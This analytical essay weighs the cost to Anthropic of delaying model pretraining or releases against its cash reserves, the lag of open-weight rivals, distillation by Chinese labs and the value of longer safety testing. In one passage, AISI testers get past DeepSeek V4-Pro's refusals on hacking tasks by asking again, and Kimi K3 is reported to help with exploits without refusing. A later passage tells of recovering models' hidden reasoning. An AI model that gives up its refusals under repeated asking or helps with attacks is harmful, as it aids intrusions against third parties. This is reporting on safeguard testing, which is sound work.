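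At the end of September, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Zvi points out that by the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still had $131.7 billion, so it had used less than $10 billion in five years. Among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves at that point, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November raised about $81 billion more.

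Most of Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 was an accounting loss that didn't use up its cash. It came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may later take shares at today's price instead of repayment. If the share price triples, the investor can claim shares worth $3 billion, and the company has to record a loss of $2 billion, even though it hasn't paid that money to anyone. Its other shareholders bear the cost, because they will own a smaller part of a more valuable company.

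Changes in the value of these notes and similar instruments accounted for $72.4 billion, or 90%, of the half-year loss. Anthropic's operations lost only $693 million, and Zvi puts its cash flow for the same six months at positive $3.9 billion. The net loss was so large because investors valued Anthropic much more highly than before, which also made it easier for the company to raise money. The net loss is therefore a poor guide to whether Anthropic could pay for a delay.

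### The bills that continue

Anthropic has promised to spend about $900.9 billion, almost all of it on computing power and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of this is due within a year of the end of September, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that the contracts run until 2045, but that roughly half of the spending falls before the end of 2030. The largest commitments are to the chip company Broadcom ($161 billion), Google ($121 billion), SpaceX's AI unit (up to $120.5 billion) and Amazon ($110 billion).

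These bills have grown quickly. In May, Anthropic's deal with SpaceX cost $1.25 billion a month. Hindustan Times reports that several new and amended agreements will raise the payments to about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing power is available, which Anthropic expects in December. Six weeks at that rate come to $4.3 billion. Anthropic also owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $250 billion combined, "regardless of actual usage".

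Anthropic's income is less certain, since many of its customers pay for what they use. The company books most of its computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess how many customers its future models will attract. If a model is late, Anthropic still has to pay on schedule for the chips meant for its users.

A shortage of chips makes a delay cheaper. In the third quarter, Anthropic rented the expensive extra capacity because customers wanted more than it could supply. If it delays pretraining during such a shortage, it can use some of the idle chips to serve customers and rent less at short notice, so the first weeks of the delay might even save money.

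By a rough calculation, Anthropic's $132 billion in cash would last about 32 months if a very long delay stopped its growth completely. Revenue would stay at the third-quarter level of $5.7 billion a month. Computing bills, if spread evenly, would average $5.9 billion a month in the first year and $9.7 billion a month from then until the end of 2030. Other cash costs were about $1.5 billion a month in the third quarter. Anthropic would therefore lose $1.7 billion a month in the first year and $5.5 billion a month after that. If it also lost half its revenue on the first day, the money would last about 21 months. Neither estimate includes the proceeds of the listing.

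The real bills won't be spread evenly, and these periods don't account for some spending that Anthropic plans but hasn't fixed in dollars, including $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips. Still, the periods are several times longer than any lead Anthropic has had, so in the formula for the longest possible delay, min(*L*, *S*/*k*), its lead would run out well before its cash.

It is debatable how much of this cash is financial slack. Anthropic's commitments are nearly seven times its cash, and Understanding AI estimates that its annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup them. A delay that permanently slowed its growth could therefore ruin the company years later, even if it paid every bill during the delay.

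Investors also react to slower growth. In mid-August, some shareholders thought Anthropic was worth $2 trillion. After quarterly growth fell from about 145% to 45%, by early estimates, expectations dropped to around $1.5 trillion, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. A company that must keep selling shares to pay for computing power has good reason to avoid a delay that looks like a slowdown. Anthropic was in that position before the listing but is much less so now.

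### What outsiders know about OpenAI

OpenAI has not published accounts like these, but its audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* in the newsletter capefearadvisors. They show revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, so OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. The operating loss was $20.9 billion and the net loss $60.4 billion. Nearly half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power.

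Figures for 2026 are unaudited and less reliable. Press reports in the summer put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $40 billion, and it has probably grown since. In late 2025 the company forecast an operating loss of $74 billion in 2028, about three-quarters of that year's expected revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. That forecast is a year old, and an operating loss isn't the same as the cash a company uses up, but it shows that OpenAI planned to depend on investors for years. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI was trying to raise another $30 billion before a possible listing in early 2027.

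OpenAI nevertheless paused training twice in 2026 and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Unless its finances had improved enormously within a few months, it was losing money at the time, which is evidence that a lab can pause without profits. It is weaker evidence that a lab can pause when short of cash, because investors were still willing to fund OpenAI and the pauses were short. At its 2025 spending rate, OpenAI would spend about $1 billion in 11 days, most of which it would have spent without the pause.

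### What six weeks of delay might cost

Neither lab has published an estimate of the income it lost by waiting, though Amodei described Anthropic's delays in launching models as "costly" in his November essay, according to Scripps News. Anthropic's growth can provide an illustrative range for its lost income.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. Suppose that it would grow by 47% again in the next one, to $24.9 billion, and that all this growth comes from new models. If every new model arrives six weeks late, the whole growth curve moves back by six weeks, out of the thirteen in a quarter. Revenue in that quarter is then lower by

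1 − 1.47^(−6/13) ≈ 16%

or about $4 billion. If new models were responsible for only half of the growth rate, the loss would be about $2 billion. If customers would have increased their use of the existing models just as quickly, it would be close to zero.

The high estimate covers only one quarter. While growth continued at this rate, revenue in every later quarter would also be 16% lower than without the delay. The gap would close only when growth levelled off. In total, a delay that moves the whole curve back costs

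(final revenue per year − present revenue per year) × length of the delay in years

Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. If it eventually levelled off at $200 billion, a six-week delay would cost about $15 billion in total, only about a ninth of the cash Anthropic had in September. This estimate assumes that customers wait for the late model. If some moved to a rival for good, revenue would also level off at a lower figure, and the loss could be much greater.

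Some evidence favours the high estimate. According to TechCentral.ie, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue last quarter, and the company says each new version of Claude has increased its sales. But customers often switch to a new version because it is better or cheaper than the last one. Many would presumably have kept paying for the old version if the new one had been late, so the 80% figure doesn't show how much revenue a delay would cost.

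Customers also don't seem to leave quickly. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Part of that increase probably came from new models, and part from companies giving the same tools to more of their staff. Zvi thinks Anthropic had a weak third quarter because users disliked several of its Opus models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic's strongest public model, Fable 5, was also unavailable for several weeks until early July. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion that quarter, after rising by $6.8 billion the quarter before. A lab that loses its clear advantage for a few months can apparently keep growing, although perhaps more slowly.

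Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the current models stay on sale, so any loss from the pretraining delay will come only when the next flagship would have been ready. By then Anthropic may have more revenue to lose, but it may also have made up part of the delay.

Anthropic seems to have chosen this delay before it had the money from the listing. Its October prospectus already said that it had "recently" decided to put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The extra $81 billion therefore can't have made the delay affordable, though the company already had about $132 billion. Investors who had read the prospectus also knew that a delay was coming, which may help explain why the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of Amodei's announcement, as WPXI's *Anthropic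 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports.

### How far open models have pushed down prices

Open-weight models could shrink these reserves. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to one, so its price tends to fall toward the cost of running it. A closed lab also has to recover the cost of developing its model. If customers consider an open model just as good, the closed lab must cut its price or lose those customers.

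The investment research company Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, TechCentral.ie reports. That is a drop of 97%, or a halving about every four months. Open models can't be responsible for all of it, because chips have improved and labs have learned to get the same performance from smaller models. When a price falls only because costs have fallen, the seller's margin doesn't have to shrink.

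The price difference is smaller at the top of the market. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's flagship at the time of the October filing. Opus models cost $5 per million input tokens in June, and Anthropic cut the price by 20% in September. If it made no other changes, Opus now costs about $4 and Kimi about $2. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July.

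Outsiders can't easily tell whether these companies cut prices because of open models, because of each other or because their own costs had fallen. In May 2024, DeepSeek offered its open-weight model V2 for about one yuan, or 14 US cents, per million tokens of input. Later that month, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97%, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free. The link to DeepSeek's release is fairly clear in that case. It is less clear for OpenAI's o3-mini, which launched in January 2025, 11 days after DeepSeek released R1, at 63% below the price of its predecessor. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, before R1 came out, and its models had been getting cheaper for years.

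Anthropic's accounts give a better idea of how much price cuts hurt a lab. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new versions and discounts in contracts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so it grew by $5.4 billion instead of $6.0 billion. If customers had bought just as much at the old prices, the adjusted margin would have been about 18% instead of 15%. They would probably have bought less, so the true effect is smaller. The September price cut to Opus affected at most one month of that quarter, so it will have a larger effect on the next one.

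Nolan attributes the fall in the margin largely to the expensive short-term computing. Anthropic was therefore paying extra to serve more customers while open models were spreading, so it is hard to argue that those models were already taking its business away.

### Paying for the newest model

The clearest evidence of what customers do comes from Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to many AI models. Open models processed 13% of the text on the platform in April and more than half by August, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there.

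These two shares imply that customers paid Anthropic at least twice as much for the same amount of text as they paid the others on average. Anthropic processed at most half of the text, and everyone else together received about a third of the money. If Anthropic processed only a quarter of the text, customers paid it about six times as much. Developers on Vercel can switch models easily, so they should be among the first to leave an overpriced one. They seem to have used cheap models for large amounts of simple work and kept paying for Claude where quality mattered. Large companies may behave differently, and Vercel is only a small part of the market.

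Falling prices don't have to shrink the market either. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argues that total spending on AI would not fall even after a 90% price cut, as long as usage keeps growing at its current pace. But labs' profits could still fall. A lab that sells ten times as many tokens at a tenth of the price has the same revenue, and it has to process each token for a tenth of the cost to keep its margin. Anthropic has fixed many of its computing costs years in advance. Its adjusted margin is 15%, so it spends $85 for every $100 of revenue. If its costs and usage stayed the same, a 20% price cut across all its products would turn that $15 profit into a $5 loss.

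Some of Anthropic's income may also come from the developers who are undercutting it, since a company that distils Claude pays for the outputs it trains on. Anthropic has tried to limit distillation, but Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* notes that the amended filing didn't show how much revenue came from it. If the amount is large, part of Anthropic's growth could disappear once those developers have the outputs they need.

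So far, cheap open models have taken away much of the profit from older capabilities but not from the newest ones, so a lab's money depends on its lead. Open models trail closed ones by only about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic warned investors that advanced models may become harder to tell apart, and that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors that don't have them.

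The monthly cost of waiting, *k*, is therefore likely to change during a delay, although the simple formula treats it as constant. It is low while the lab's existing model is still the best available, and it rises once customers can get something as good for less. Suppose an open model as good as Claude appeared at half the price, and Anthropic had to halve the price of the models that bring in 80% of its revenue. If customers didn't buy more in response, Anthropic would lose about $2.3 billion a month, compared with an adjusted profit of about $0.8 billion a month in the third quarter. Even then, under the earlier assumptions about its bills, the cash it held in September would last almost two years.

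## Do fast-following open-weight models use up the lead?

Anthropic's cash would outlast any lead it has had, so how long it can delay a release depends more on how quickly others catch up. Discussions of who might catch up focus mostly on open-weight models, and Chinese companies make nearly all of the best ones. Most estimates put these three to ten months behind the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer.

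### How far behind are they?

Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed models by four months on average from January to late May 2026. It had previously put the lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. For each day in the 2026 period, it counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model.

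The method favors open models. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If its best estimate had to be higher, the lag would rise to six months. The difference in scores also suggests a lag of about six months, since open models were 8 points behind on average and the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year.

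Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. This differs from the gap between open and closed models, because Meta's open Llama models were American and Alibaba, a Chinese company, keeps some of its best models closed.

The gap between open and closed models on hacking narrowed and may then have widened. AISI measured lags of six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the two groups on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months before it, but was nearly seven months behind on the simulated networks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put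 the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking.

Forecasts also differ. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of tasks that each could complete. It calculated that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If both trends continued, the gap would vanish in about 11 months. But after the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American labs made distillation harder, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag could grow to nine months.

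All these measurements give the age of the closed model that an open model has just matched, but a lab deciding whether to wait needs to know how long others will take to match its current model. The two numbers are the same only if everyone advances steadily. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

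### What release dates leave out

Labs often use a model internally for months before they sell it, and comparing release dates misses that time. GLM-5.3, which Anthropic says nearly matches Mythos at exploits, was already available when *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discussed it on 21 August. The model therefore came out at most ten weeks after Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. The lag was up to four and a half months from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, and up to six months from the day Anthropic's staff first used an early, weaker version.

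ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published an essay in December 2026 on what would happen to Chinese AI if American labs slowed down. The essay adds two months to the American lead, which would raise Epoch AI's seven months to nine. The reason given is that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are a personal estimate, and outsiders have little to check it against.

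Public tests can also make open models look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on tests with unpublished questions, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the published ones. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest, though some of the difference may come from companies that host the open models badly.

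### If the delay outlasts the lag

The simple argument against waiting is that a lab falls behind if it delays a release for longer than its lead. A lab that is four months ahead of the best open model and waits six months ends up two months behind. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". Sacks argued that America could not afford to slow AI down with excessive regulation when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

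On this view, waiting also does little for the public, because a similar model without working safeguards will soon be available anyway. A lab can monitor users, block dangerous requests and ban people who abuse its model only if it keeps the weights private. Refusal training is often easy to undo. AISI's tests support the point about safeguards. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got around this by asking again a few times. Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

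Although anyone can download Kimi K3, most people who do can't run it on their own machines, because its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes and it needs at least eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips. They can rent it from a hosting company, which could in principle monitor them. A well-funded criminal group could avoid this monitoring by running the model itself.

The Chinese government could also stop its companies from publishing weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* infers from the government's inaction that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. They might decide differently about a model that could be used against China.

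DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known case of an open model putting pressure on a leader. It came out on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls it the first really capable open model that reasons at length before answering. A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive, and that OpenAI would deliver much better models and "pull up some releases".

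It is hard to find a release whose date R1 definitely changed. OpenAI released o3-mini within two weeks of R1, but Altman had already said on 17 January, before R1 came out, roughly when to expect it. He also didn't suggest that OpenAI would shorten its safety tests. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, so it was hardly a threat to OpenAI's business at that point. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are different, because these models can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. R1 therefore shows that a follower can make a leader want to hurry before the follower has caught up, but not that a follower can overtake a leader that waits.

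### Followers that need someone to follow

Whether a follower would overtake the leader depends on how it has kept up so far. ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who rides close behind another to meet less wind. It calls this drafting, and uses the term for every way a follower gains from a leader's progress. Followers distill leaders' models, read about techniques that have already worked, hear gossip, and sometimes steal secrets. A follower that buys the same training data or practice tasks a few months after the leader may also pay a tenth of the price, and can spend the savings on something else.

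If followers depend heavily on the leader's released models, a leader that stops releasing models also slows its followers. mtslive had already argued in *America First* that Chinese labs that depend on American models might not be able to take the lead if public American models stopped improving. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares such labs to a water-skier, who can sometimes move faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

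ChinaTalk takes its main numbers from a study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese labs. From the way that capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP calculated that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about half that. IFP attributes the other 6.5 months to distillation, meaning the kind that American labs forbid. (Developers also distil their own models, to make smaller and cheaper versions, as CNAS (2026) explains.)

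The 13-month figure assumes that each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each would be worth a little over three months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* values a tenfold advantage at one to two years. On the same assumption, a 16-fold advantage would be worth 14 to 29 months, so IFP's figure is on the cautious side. If the larger estimates are right, something has helped Chinese labs recover even more than 6.5 months.

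That something need not be distillation, and there is little direct evidence on how much distillation helps. According to ChinaTalk, IFP relied partly on DeepSeek's own experiments with R1. Hindustan Times describes an experiment of this kind, in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. The gain is large, but the model being trained was small and the examples came from another DeepSeek model. A Chinese model that is already close to the frontier may gain much less from training on Claude's outputs.

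### How drafting changes the cost of waiting

ChinaTalk makes its argument without a formula, but a simple one shows what it depends on. Let *G* be the leader's gap over the follower in months, and *D* the length of the delay. Let *d* be the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader's new releases. If the leader releases nothing for *D* months, the follower makes only (1 − *d*) × *D* months of progress, while the leader's best public model stays where it was. Just before the leader releases again,

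gap after delay = *G* − (1 − *d*) × *D*

Suppose the leading lab is seven months ahead, as American labs have been on average, and delays its next model by six months. If it keeps improving its models internally at the usual speed, its lead will grow again as soon as it releases one.

| Share of progress that depends on the leader (*d*) | Gap just before the next release | Gap just after it |
|---|---|---|
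| 0 | 1 month | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 4 months | 10 months |
| 1 | 7 months | 13 months |

The simple argument against waiting assumes that *d* is zero. Even then, the leader stays ahead in this case because the delay is shorter than the gap. With a *d* of 0.5, the leader could wait 14 months before the follower caught up with its public model. A *d* of 1 is hard to believe, because it would mean the follower never caught up.

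Nobody has measured *d*, and it can't be taken from IFP's finding that distillation recovers half of the expected lead, because that finding is about the size of a gap rather than the speed of progress. If Chinese labs would be 13 months behind without distillation, cutting off distillation sets them back by 6.5 months once, however long the delay lasts. That could cancel all of their progress in a six-month delay, but only about a quarter of it in a two-year delay. On IFP's figures, American labs that released nothing new would therefore lose first place among public models after 13 months at the latest, rather than 6.5.

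The formula also spreads the effect evenly over the delay, which is probably wrong. When the leader stops releasing models, a follower seven months behind can still distil the better ones already released. So *d* may be close to zero in the first months and rise as the follower catches up and runs out of better models to distil. Drafting would then do little to preserve the size of a lead, but would make it harder for a follower that is close behind to overtake the leader.

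Followers may not need access to the model to catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with little public information. Once people know that something is possible, they are more willing to spend money trying it. Rivals learned what a model could do from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, even though most of them couldn't distil it.

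### If the labs stop distillation themselves

American labs have been trying to make their models harder to copy while still releasing them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for users trying to extract it. Anthropic thinks its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%.

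If such measures worked completely, Chinese labs would fall back to about 13 months behind. Withholding a model would slow them no further, so drafting would no longer be a reason to delay releases. In the formula, *G* would be 13 and *d* would be zero, so a six-month delay would leave a gap of seven months, the same as with a *G* of 7 and a *d* of 1. The longer lead would give the lab time to delay a release, and it could keep selling its models until a delay was needed.

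Hindustan Times reports that the protection might cost Anthropic about 5% to 7% of its revenue. That would be $3 billion to $5 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. The protection also may not last, since Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around it. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

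Programming ability is especially hard to protect from copying. When Claude works on a developer's computer, its reasoning can stay hidden, but the developer has to see which files it edits and which tests it runs. A Chinese lab can train on those actions and check the resulting code by running it. MiniMax, a Chinese company that mainly wanted this kind of data, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported in February 2026. Coding is also where Chinese models are closest to American ones, and it is the skill that matters most for building better AI models and for hacking.

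### What Chinese labs can do on their own

Much of China's AI progress is homegrown. In written testimony to a US House committee in April, Kyle Chan listed several Chinese inventions that reduce the cost of running large models, including an attention method from DeepSeek that Z.ai has also adopted. (Attention is how a model relates the parts of a text to one another.) More than half of the top authors presenting papers at the main global AI conference are of Chinese origin, although many of them work abroad.

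ChinaTalk replies that these inventions also help American labs, which have made more of their own and can run more experiments. This is a fair answer to the claim that Chinese labs are simply more efficient, but it doesn't show how fast Chinese labs would move without American models to learn from.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, gives reasons to think that Chinese labs would adapt if they could no longer distil American models. Distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and the big improvements come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Labs could also pay experts to write the examples. Zyphra prefers to distil because it is much cheaper and faster, and the researcher suspects that Chinese labs do so for the same reason. If so, losing access to American models would raise a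 Chinese lab's costs and delay it somewhat, but wouldn't stop it.

That matters more for a long delay than for a short one, because hiring experts and building new training tasks takes time. It also takes chips, which Chinese labs are short of. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents.

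Some Chinese companies already want to depend less on American models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. The reported reasons included fear of the White House and the view that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to overtake. The ban slows ByteDance now but would make it less vulnerable if American labs stopped releasing models.

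Anthropic gives distillation a larger role. It has written that Chinese labs have come close only because of their talent, loopholes in the export controls on chips, and large-scale distillation. Anthropic wants the American government to act against distillation, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. According to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the White House similarly accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand and on data taken from American labs. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that China's embassy called such accusations entirely unfounded.

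### The nearer rivals are closed

ChinaTalk's argument assumes that all the leading American labs wait, most likely because a law requires it. It is much weaker for one lab that waits alone. If Anthropic withholds a model while OpenAI and Google release theirs, Chinese labs can learn from those models instead, so *d* is close to zero. An exception would be a skill that only one lab's models have. Early in 2026, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* described Claude Opus 4.6 as better than any other model at carrying out long tasks with tools, which made it worth copying, but predicted that this advantage would fade within months.

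A lab that waits alone also has to worry about American rivals, which are usually closer than any open model. The table lists Epoch AI's scores for models released by the end of April 2026. The last column converts the difference in points to months, at a rate of 15 points a year.

| Developer and model | Type | Score | Behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | Closed | 159.4 | – |
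| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 156.6 | About 2 months |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 156.2 | About 2.5 months |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Closed | 155.1 | About 3.5 months |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 | Open | 151.6 | About 6 months |

The scores are uncertain by several points, so the order of the closed models could easily be different. But the general pattern still held in late autumn, when Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 on another index, from Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware placed OpenAI, Google and Meta between them.

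In the basic race model, only the second team limits how careful the leader can be, and in 2026 the second team was another American company with its own chips. If a lab is two months ahead of such a rival and delays a release by six months, it will be four months behind when it releases, at least as far as customers can see. Removing every open model from the market wouldn't change that. Open models do affect prices, and they matter more for the other half of the simple argument, because a closed rival can at least put safeguards on what it sells.

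### Delaying pretraining instead

Drafting gives less protection to a lab that delays pretraining. Such a lab has no better model in reserve, and it usually keeps selling its existing models, so followers can keep learning from them. The delay hurts followers only later, when they have to wait longer for the leader's next model.

Anthropic's six-week delay would reduce a seven-month lead over Chinese labs to about five and a half months if drafting made no difference, and a two-month lead over an American rival to about two weeks. But Anthropic's pause in general releases keeps its new frontier models away from distillers. The delay therefore shortens its lead over Chinese labs while the pause helps protect it, and neither measure slows OpenAI.

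Governments or labs could also slow development by limiting computing power. If American labs gave up half of theirs, they would still have eight times as much as the Chinese labs. On IFP's figures, the lead expected from their advantage in computing power would fall from 13 months to a little under ten. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up some of the American lead but probably not all of it, and that longer release delays would probably preserve the lead or even lengthen it. Both conclusions are about the United States as a whole. A single American lab that halved its computing power would be at a much greater disadvantage if its American rivals kept all of theirs.

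## What safety does the extra time buy?

Money and a lead let a lab delay a release, but the benefit depends on how people use the time. If the lab waits six weeks and then launches the same model with the same faults, it may only have postponed the harm.

### When waiting helps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses a simple model of AI safety. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range ends at the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer is safe as long as its frontier stays within its range. Safety research extends the range, testing shows roughly where it ends, and restraint keeps the developer from going past that point too early.

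Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where some patches of slime give off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a weak flashlight for finding the slime and a heat lamp that melts it harmlessly. Stopping makes them safer only if they use the lamp while stopped.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at a constant speed whatever the firms do, so a pause always brings them closer to safety. Carlsmith doesn't assume this. Suppose that the next model will have a capability of *C* points, that the safety range ends at *R* points, and that safety research extends the range by *g* points a year. If *C* is greater than *R*, the developer has to wait

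wait in years = (*C* − *R*)/*g*

If the model is 5 points beyond the range, the wait is six months when *g* is 10 points a year and two years when *g* is 2.5. If *g* is zero, the model stays beyond the range however long the lab waits.

Carlsmith calls his model highly simplified. Real AI systems have many abilities, and a lab may know how to handle a system's hacking skills but not its knowledge of biology. Safety is also a matter of degree, although he thinks the model works for whatever level of risk one accepts. Each developer has its own capability frontier and safety range, so a careful lab's delay doesn't make a careless rival safer unless the lab shares what it learns.

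### How long it takes to find a danger

OpenAI's tests offer the best public evidence on whether more time uncovers more dangers. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3.

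A person familiar with the GPT-4 tests said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. If OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for only a week, it might have released the model without knowing about them. This is direct evidence that more testing time can improve safety, but it comes from one anonymous source and concerns one model. A larger team might also have found the capabilities sooner.

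Six months of testing can involve less work than it seems. OpenAI's outside experts each spent between 10 and 40 hours testing GPT-4 over several months, according to the Financial Times (2023). OpenAI used their findings to retrain the model before its wider launch. A lab could fit 40 hours of testing into a single week, but it would be harder to fit in several rounds of testing and retraining.

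OpenAI had already squeezed its tests into one week in May 2024, before it launched GPT-4o. Three people told The Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) that some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new test for catastrophic risks because the company's leaders had set a launch date. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that OpenAI sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests began, and quotes one source as saying "We basically failed at the process".

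An OpenAI spokesman admitted that the GPT-4o launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the 2025 story, a spokesperson referred it to the updated Preparedness Framework, which covers OpenAI's standards for safeguards, and did not address how long its testers had.

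Shorter tests aren't always worse. Software can run thousands of test questions on a model in an hour, and a model that closely resembles its predecessor may need less checking. But City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that at least one person testing OpenAI's models in 2025 called the company's move to shorter tests "reckless" and said it should now be more cautious.

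OpenAI also had far more money by then. Investors valued it at $300 billion, but it allowed less time for testing than it had for GPT-4. The *Financial Times*' sources said it wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

### Access as well as time

Outside testers had similar problems in 2026. Some had only days to study a model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several groups often had to share one connection to the model with capped usage, so they couldn't run large tests before the release. For a group that has reached its cap, doubling the cap would help about as much as doubling the time, without delaying the release.

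Good tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against the governments of Russia and North Korea.

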